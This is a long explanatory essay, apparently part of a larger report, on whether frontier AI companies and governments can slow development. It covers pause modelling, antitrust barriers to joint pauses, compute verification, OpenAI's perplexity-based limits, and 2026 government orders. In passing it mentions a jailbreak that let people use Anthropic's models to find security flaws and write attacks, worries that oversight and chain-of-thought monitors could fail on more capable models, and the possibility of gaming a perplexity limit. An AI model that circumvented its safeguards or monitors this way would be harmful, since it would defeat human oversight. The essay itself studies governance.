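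*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what one company could achieve between the arrival of AI that automates programming for machine learning and the arrival of AI that outperforms top human scientists in every field. In the model, three companies racing each other use half their computing power for capability research, get through this period in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If all three followed the rule that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

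If only one company adopted that rule, it would nearly stop its capability research. Its two rivals would then cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk would fall by 18 percentage points, to 57%. Gan emphasises that this is only 27% of the improvement from a common rule, but it would still be a very large reduction for one company to achieve.

Most of the reduction in risk comes from the pausing company no longer adding to the danger itself. Even if its rivals didn't react at all, Gan's assumptions imply a risk of about 61%. That estimate would be too optimistic if the main danger comes from the first company to build advanced AI, since another company would soon take the leader's place.

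Gan's numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. In the model, a small amount of restraint could also make rivals speed up if the commercial prize is small compared with the companies' other potential gains.

### What a pause buys

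A simpler calculation covers only the date when any developer first reaches a given capability. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival, stops making progress for *P* months, and then resumes at its old speed, while its rivals' speed stays the same. If the leader would have reached the capability in month *T*, it now does so in month *T* + *P*. The nearest rival still reaches it in month *T* + *L*. The pause therefore delays the first arrival by *L* or *P* months, whichever is smaller.

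| Who pauses | Lead over the nearest company still working | Length of pause | Delay for the field | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 4 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months ahead |
| The leader | 4 months | 12 months | 4 months | 8 months behind |
| A company in second place | None | 12 months | None | Much further behind |
| The top three together | 7 months | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months behind the nearest outsider |

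In the second row, the pause delays the field by four months, and then a different company takes the lead. The last eight months of the pause delay only the company that paused. When several companies pause together, *L* becomes the group's lead over the nearest company outside it, so a joint pause could achieve more if the companies could arrange it.

On this measure, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay gained the world at most six weeks, and the full six only if Anthropic was at least that far ahead. If OpenAI was ahead, the delay gained nothing. But a pause could be useful even if it didn't change the date of first arrival. A company in second place could use one to find out why its models misbehave and publish what it learned, which might help the leader.

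### Would rivals really keep their pace?

The calculation assumes that rivals carry on as before, but some of them depend on the leader. They read its papers, hire its staff and copy its product ideas. They can also train their models on its models' answers, a technique called distillation. If the leader pauses, they will eventually have nothing new to copy from it.

This slows rivals only after they have caught up. Suppose again that the leader is four months ahead and pauses for twelve. The nearest rival takes four months to reach the leader's current level, partly by copying, and then advances at half the speed because it has no leader to copy. The pause still delays a capability just beyond today's best model by only about four months. But for a capability that the leader would have reached in six months, the rival now needs 4 + 12 = 16 months and the leader needs 12 + 6 = 18. The rival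 still gets there first, but ten months later than the leader would have without a pause.

Half speed is a guess. It is probably too low for the strongest American rivals, which do plenty of original research, but it might be about right for a company that relies heavily on distillation.

Other effects would shorten the delay. Customers and ambitious researchers might move to a rival that was still advancing, giving it more money and better staff. The pausing company would probably also make up some of the lost time later, because it would have more chips by then. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, and companies that halve the share they use for research take 22 months to get through the dangerous period instead of 18.

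When AI speeds up research, a short lead in time can be a large lead in progress. Gan's companies need about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and only three to cover the second, which carries three-quarters of the danger. When the leader finishes, a rival four months behind hasn't reached the halfway point. A leader that saved its four months for the second half could spend seven months on it instead of three and still not be overtaken.

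A month's lead may be much more valuable later than it is now, which is a reason not to use all of it early. But nobody knows how far along the companies are, and a company that keeps saving its lead for a more dangerous moment may never slow down.

### How far apart are the developers?

Estimates of the gaps between American companies are very rough. Amodei says the leaders are rarely more than a few months apart, and the timing of Anthropic's and OpenAI's hacking models is consistent with that. Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview in March 2026, and by August 7 OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra might be "Critical" for cybersecurity. That suggests a gap of no more than about five months in hacking ability, but it is weak evidence about the gap in other abilities or about which company is ahead now.

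Estimates of how far China lags depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A few months earlier, it had put the average lag of open-weight models from any country at about three months, even though many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

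Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, put American systems "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. It also reported that Chinese companies seemed to be keeping more of their best models to themselves. If so, the models anyone can download are becoming a worse guide to how good China's best models are. American companies hold back strong models too, so comparing public models could understate or overstate the real lead.

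According to Anthropic, Chinese developers have excellent researchers but too few advanced chips, because of American export controls. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It argues that Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones partly by getting around the controls and distilling American models. Anthropic thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both.

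Anthropic stands to benefit from this argument because the Chinese developers are its competitors. A chip shortage could also push those developers to find more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that finding such methods also takes a lot of computing power, which is probably true but doesn't establish how many months the controls add.

If Anthropic is right, tighter controls would help American companies win and let them pause together for longer without being overtaken. But controls that lengthen the lead may also increase enmity, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests a leader that fears its rival more will give up more safety to beat it.

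### The race to the top

Amodei has a different answer to the collective action problem. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company adopts a responsible practice, succeeds commercially, and so puts pressure on its rivals to adopt it too. In his November essay, he says he asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turn down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Published safety research and pressure from customers or the media can have a similar effect.

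There is some evidence that AI companies follow each other's example on safety. Other companies wrote safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and Altman promised embedded evaluators within hours of Amodei doing so. But these practices require relatively little sacrifice. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do would require far more, and Anthropic has dropped its version of that promise, leaving the conditional commitments in Appendix A of its policy. One company's example may therefore work well for getting others to adopt audits but poorly for getting them to slow down.

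Critics also object that Anthropic has to build frontier models to have this influence, which pushes everyone else to go faster. Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that the strategy works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies this trade-off. Outsiders can't easily check that, because nobody knows how fast OpenAI and Google would have gone without Anthropic.

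Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment work, but no slowdown longer than the democracies' lead over China. If that lead is about seven months, his plan allows a slowdown of only about seven months. Getting a year or two would require much more effective chip controls, a Chinese slowdown, or Chinese developers that depend on American progress more than this simple calculation assumes.

### "They could just stop"

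Some critics think this overcomplicates a simple matter. Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division, said, "They could just stop."

In September, David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to agree not to build superintelligence. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he told the two companies they were the frontier, so such an agreement was "the easiest way not to build superintelligence". He wanted them to stop asking for either special treatment under antitrust law or an approval process that would replace product liability. In an interview described in 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that making their products safe was a basic duty they shouldn't bargain over. He was open to transparency rules and genuinely independent audits.

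Both companies have shown that they can stop some training on their own, but if both stopped, the delay would last only until Google, xAI, Meta or a Chinese developer caught up. That may not bother Sacks, who opposes an industry-wide slowdown and told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic". His dare is more useful as a test of the companies' sincerity than as a plan for slowing AI.

The argument that "they could just stop" is stronger as a claim about what a company should be willing to do. Häggström similarly suggested that Anthropic could give up the project whatever its rivals did. Amodei replies that a careful company can make the whole field safer by staying in it. His reply depends on the strength of the evidence that Anthropic's influence on safety outweighs its influence on the speed of AI development.

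Some safety researchers doubt that even a careful company in the lead would have enough time. They worry that the methods that control today's models will fail on much more capable ones, and that a company with a three-month lead could use all of it for safety work and still face a high risk of losing control. They think a lead of two or three years would help far more, but few of them expect any company to have one.

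In Gan's model, even if all three companies slow down together, a delay of about four months only cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 66%. A twelve-month delay cuts it to 47%. Reducing it to 6% in the model takes 51 months, more than twice the longest lead that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure over China.

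## Could the companies agree to slow down together?

A joint pause could delay the field longer than one company pausing alone. Several chief executives have said they would welcome something like a joint pause, but none has written down terms that the others could sign.

When Anthropic offered in June to pause alongside its rivals, it wanted several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It added that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

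The trigger for a slowdown could be a date, an amount of computing power or a test result. IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests setting thresholds for automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move chips and staff from the risky research to other work, such as running existing models for customers.

The companies would probably find it harder to agree on when to end the pause. A fixed date is easy to check, but the danger may be just as great on that date. A condition such as "when we can control the model" makes more sense, but nobody knows how to test for it. The companies would also need a judge with no stake in the decision, since a company that wants to resume will tend to find its own evidence convincing.

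### The coordinated pausing scheme

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published the most developed plan for a joint pause in 2023. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research.
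3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. The developers resume once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

If Anthropic found that a new model could carry out cyberattacks that its safeguards couldn't prevent, the third step would require OpenAI and Google to stop work on similar models, even if their own had passed every test. Because Anthropic wouldn't have to stop alone, it would lose less by reporting the failure and have less reason to hide it. But a company that had fallen behind might be glad to fail a test if that made the leaders stop too. Someone would also have to decide which models count as "similar".

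Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

- **Voluntary pausing.** The companies promise nothing, but face public pressure to pause when a model fails.
- **A pausing agreement.** The companies sign a contract with each other. Each commits to have a third party test its models, to tell the others about failures, and to pause until it meets the thresholds.
- **A mutual auditor.** Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests all their models. When one company's model fails, the auditor notifies the others, and they pause too.
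- **A legal requirement.** The government makes pausing compulsory.

The first version is close to what already happens. It gives a company no assurance about its rivals, which may not reveal that they have paused. Anthropic, for example, did not reveal its pause for much of the summer.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

A contract would give more assurance, but in the United States it might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Under the "rule of reason", courts judge most agreements between competitors case by case, asking whether they help competition more than they harm it.

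Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", because they are nearly always harmful. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, a court won't ask whether they had a good reason.

A joint pause looks like the bakeries' agreement. Competitors would agree to hold back better products, and their customers would have to wait. The companies might sincerely want to prevent a disaster, but a good motive doesn't legalize the kind of agreement that courts condemn outright.

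The companies' lawyers would probably start with *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs much of American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Court ruled against the association, but only after weighing the limit's effects on competition. It wrote that it would ordinarily condemn such a limit outright, but that a sports league can't exist unless rival teams agree on some things, such as the rules of the game.

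AI companies could ask for the same case-by-case treatment, but the comparison isn't very close. Football can't exist unless rivals cooperate, whereas AI companies have been building models for years without cooperating. They would have to argue that safe superhuman AI is a product no company can make while racing the others.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a bigger problem for the companies. An engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the country, and the Court refused to consider whether it was too dangerous for one profession. So even a judge who agreed to weigh the benefits and harms of a joint pause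 might refuse to count safety as a benefit.

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk | How well it might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Low, because there is no agreement | Poorly; any company can resume when it likes |
| Pausing agreement | High; a court might condemn it outright | Well, if the companies can detect and punish cheating |
| Mutual auditor | Uncertain | Fairly well, if the auditor sees enough |
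| Legal requirement | None for obeying it | Well, if the government enforces it |

Companies could adopt three versions of a pause without a new law, and the one with the least legal risk is also the weakest in practice. Felstead explains that this is hard to avoid because anyone suing the companies has to show that they made an agreement and what its terms were. Written commitments, notices of failed tests, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also evidence for the plaintiff.

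The mutual auditor helps a little because the companies sign nothing with each other, but one company's failed test still stops its rivals' work, much as a direct agreement would. The companies would have a better argument for case-by-case treatment if the auditor were independent and used objective tests that left it no discretion over the outcome.

David Sacks did not account for this difficulty in his September dare. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI not to build superintelligence would be the riskiest version in the table. Even OpenAI's old charter could cause trouble. OpenAI can lawfully stop competing by itself, but it also promised to help its rival, and Felstead points out that the rival would presumably have to agree to the help.

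The companies have already been sued over an alleged pact to slow development. A plaintiff named Buist filed the suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18, six days after Amodei's rivals endorsed pacing (Hetzscholdt, *The Buist lawsuit*, 2026). The executives' public statements had named no common limit or date, which should make a pact hard to prove, but the companies still have to pay lawyers to answer the claim.

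### Could the law make room for a pause?

One reply is that catastrophic risk differs in kind from the risk of shoddy engineering. A customer who wants a sturdy bridge can pay for a more careful engineer, but choosing a careful AI company doesn't protect anyone from a disaster caused by a different one. Felstead thinks a court might treat monitored pauses more leniently for this sort of reason, and it seems to be the companies' best argument. But they would risk a great deal by relying on it. The federal government, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, the case could last years, and a company that loses to private plaintiffs may owe three times the damage it caused.

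Guidance from the enforcement agencies would reduce that risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. They took comments until May 21, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for "clear antitrust safe harbors" for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

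The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have published new ones by early December. Restoring the old text would do little to protect an agreement to pause. Its "safety zones" covered groups with no more than 20% of a market, or joint research that faced at least three independent rivals. The leading AI companies would have trouble meeting either condition.

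The companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states how it would respond to a proposed plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued several to medical suppliers that wanted to work together, according to ProMarket. But those suppliers wanted to produce more protective equipment, while the AI companies would be asking to produce less. A letter also doesn't rule out later enforcement or prevent lawsuits by others.

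In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance or review letters. One warned of the "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought the agencies should not trade competition against safety at all, and cited the engineers' case.

Congress could go further than the agencies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already requires courts to judge joint research case by case, and it lets companies that notify the government limit damages to the actual harm. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead suggests an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

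He also describes a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would exempt companies exchanging "information or assistance" to reduce risks from frontier models. The bill would clearly protect a warning to rivals about a dangerous capability, but a promise to stop training may not count as either. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes a narrower proposal to protect joint security work, partly because American companies are not working together to stop Chinese rivals from copying their models.

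The companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration called the bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had already doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request "a ruse".

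Their suspicion has some basis. Companies that pause together would save a lot of money on chips without losing customers to each other, so they might like a slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. But not every official has dismissed the idea. A senior American enforcer said in mid-September that the agencies needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

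Companies also shouldn't use antitrust law as an excuse to do nothing. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Felstead thinks such work, like sharing incident reports, probably raises no serious antitrust problem.

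The cleanest way to make a joint pause legal would be a law that requires developers to stop when they cross a threshold, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Felstead considers this the least likely option in the near term. Encouragement from the White House wouldn't be enough, because in a 1940 case about oil companies the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gives no immunity for fixing prices.

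### What embedded evaluators can and can't do

Even if the law allowed an agreement, each company would want to know whether the others had really stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators work inside their companies, and those evaluators might be able to find out.

METR's autumn review of Anthropic gives the best idea of what such a team may see. METR had internal data on computing power, which could reveal a large training run that a company had promised not to start. But Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power, and evaluators would need a very similar check to verify a pause.

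Companies also have a lot of control over what the evaluators publish. Anthropic redacted most of METR's strongest evidence. For an ordinary outside evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve its post. In return, it got access to the model's raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. This may be a fair trade for a report on one model's abilities. But in a joint pause, rivals would need to hear promptly if a company had cheated, and that company could not have a veto over the message.

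METR can dispute a company's conclusions in public, as it did with Anthropic's risk reports, but no third party then decides who is right. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it depends on the companies for access.

Neither company has announced anything that would give embedded evaluators the power to stop a training run. Evaluators can warn the staff, the board or the public, but someone with authority then has to act. This may be enough for a pause between companies, because the main deterrent to cheating is that rivals would resume training, and they need only a reliable report of cheating to do so.

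### Checking that training has stopped

An evaluator working at the company's headquarters could still miss a training run in a distant data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes in detail a stricter system that would check the chips. The institute is a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely.

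Under their plan, governments would first find the chips using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence work, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies make them. Owners would have to keep any large group of chips in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of the inspectors' work.

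The plan would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

If one H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, which is a fairly generous assumption, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ calculations. A secret data centre with 16,000 of these chips could do it in about 17 hours. A small hidden cluster is therefore tolerable for a while, but inspectors must not miss a big one.

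Finding the chips doesn't show how they are being used. During a pause, companies would presumably keep running their existing models for customers, so inspectors would have to distinguish that from training. This is getting harder because, in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers for the training process to score, which can look a lot like serving customers.

Researchers could also keep finding better training methods, so that a permitted run next year produces a stronger model than a banned run would today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well. Governments have experience restricting research on nuclear and chemical weapons, but ideas are much easier to hide than data centres. A pause of a few months might work without research restrictions if companies accepted that progress would jump when it ended, but a pause of several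 years probably wouldn't.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Computing power is an imperfect trigger for a pause because companies keep learning to do more with the same chips. In late November OpenAI suggested measuring part of the result of training instead. Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

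To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model text it hasn't seen before and records the probability the model gave to each correct token, meaning a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is that probability, so lower scores are better. If a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its log-perplexity is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. It has predicted as well as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens.

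The scores below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them into the probability the model typically gave the right token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
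| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki doesn't know what those further abilities will be, and he expects the main ways of monitoring models to work less well by then. He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. This is useful because it gives a pause a purpose and a condition for ending it.

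On November 30 Altman and Brockman expanded the idea into a proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

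That criticism is too harsh if OpenAI fills in the details, but the details are the hard part. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not set the first threshold or said what evidence would show that people can monitor a model well enough. OpenAI also hasn't named anyone to review the evidence or order a pause.

Perplexity is also flawed, because it depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes Anthropic's models look better on this measure. Suppose two models find a passage equally hard to predict, with a total score of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the first model's log-perplexity is 0.90 and the second's is 0.69,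 so the second appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct, and they are probably right, since testers could divide the total by the number of letters instead.

A more serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The models improved enormously over that period, mostly through training after pretraining, and a limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that improvement.

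Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, adds that a company could probably worsen its score on purpose without losing any abilities it cares about. He would rather cap computing power, and worries that companies held below a limit would keep accumulating better methods. Ajeya Cotra of METR is more positive and hopes other companies will publish their scores. Publishing them would help even without a limit, because each company could see roughly how fast its rivals' pretraining was improving.

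Altman connected the proposal to the White House Accord, whose signatories promised to meet and establish standards. If they used those meetings to adopt a binding limit, that would be an agreement to pause, with all the antitrust risk that carries. Each company could instead publish its own limit and hope that the others copied it. That would be legally safer, but a company could drop its limit as easily as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

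### Companies outside the agreement

An agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they think another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Outsiders can test Chinese models without the companies' permission or help if the weights are published, as METR has done with models from DeepSeek and Qwen. But these tests can happen only after release, when it is too late to recall the model, and they don't show what a company is training now.

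A real international pause would therefore need governments. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of the council that runs it. Each could use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other instead of relying on its assurances. The two would draw in other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on those that refused. Everyone could keep using existing AI during the halt, which might last for decades.

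The plan's proponents acknowledge that it would give up benefits from better AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create some new opportunities for authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing towards superintelligence is far more dangerous. Someone who thinks the danger is small, or that companies can manage it with a year or two of extra safety work, would think the plan sacrifices far too much.

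The two governments would also have to want a slowdown at the same time. American leaders would have to give up an advantage, and Chinese leaders would have to stop while behind, unless the agreement let them catch up first. One expert said in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that slowing the AI race could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Governments could count missiles, and private companies weren't selling them to hundreds of millions of customers, the way they now sell AI.

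Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They still want governments to prepare the inspections now, because the chips will become harder to find as more of them spread around the world.

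## What do governments already decide, and what would binding rules add?

Governments already make some decisions about frontier AI, although none has built the inspection system that an international halt would need. In June 2026, without a law written for the purpose, the Trump administration forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own.

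### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, the company's two most capable models. The order covered foreign citizens everywhere, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. Quartz (2026) reported that the company had roughly 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

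Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. A US company had told them researchers had found one that let people use the models to look for unknown security flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that some people suspected officials had singled out Anthropic because of its earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

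Lutnick's use of the law was new, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He cited one power to set temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another to require licences for exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

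On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5. Four days later, the government relaxed the controls further, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, according to Fortune (2026).

The order affected work inside the company, unlike most limits on releases. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to use its best models. A longer order like this could slow research at any company that employs many foreigners, though officials don't seem to have intended that.

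### The request to OpenAI

On June 24 Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". Two White House offices that deal with cybersecurity and science policy made the request. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

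OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout of its most powerful model. It gave officials the names of possible customers and received their feedback. The company called the arrangement voluntary but did not want it to become the "long-term default", according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Altman accepted the case for extensive testing but wrote, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers," teiss reported.

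After more tests by a Commerce Department centre, OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that an executive order Trump signed on June 2 bars any mandatory licensing of AI models. The order also invites companies to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before a wider release.

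The official may be right about the law, but the government had just forced Anthropic's best models off the market, so OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse a request. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, complained that it had "no consistent rules". Companies could neither look up the criteria for approval nor appeal a refusal.

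The arrangement kept GPT-5.6 from most customers for about two weeks. It did not require OpenAI to stop training or using its models internally, so it probably did little to slow the company's research.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can also punish a company for setting its own limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

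In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

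On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on non-military work.

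Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She found no evidence that officials really expected sabotage. They had conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar models, and they had kept negotiating for a contract after declaring the company a danger. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

A week later the Pentagon said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). It had also labelled the company a risk under a second law, from 2018, which defines such risks more broadly. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that second label by two votes to one. The majority said Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by shaping its behaviour in each new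 version. It accepted that Anthropic meant well, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

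Both rulings stand for now because they concern different laws. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

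Thayer (2026), who supports the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the armed forces face too much uncertainty if a supplier they rely on keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it does little to justify stopping contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which is one of the measures Lin found illegal.

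The dispute shows that a company may lose a lot of money by steering its own technology. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic survived, but a smaller company might have given in.

The appeals court's reasoning could also matter if a company paused development. The majority wrote that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", meaning it needs regular updates. If a company withheld an update because the new model seemed dangerous, the Pentagon might argue that this too made the company an unreliable supplier. No court has considered that argument.

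### Laws in force or on the way

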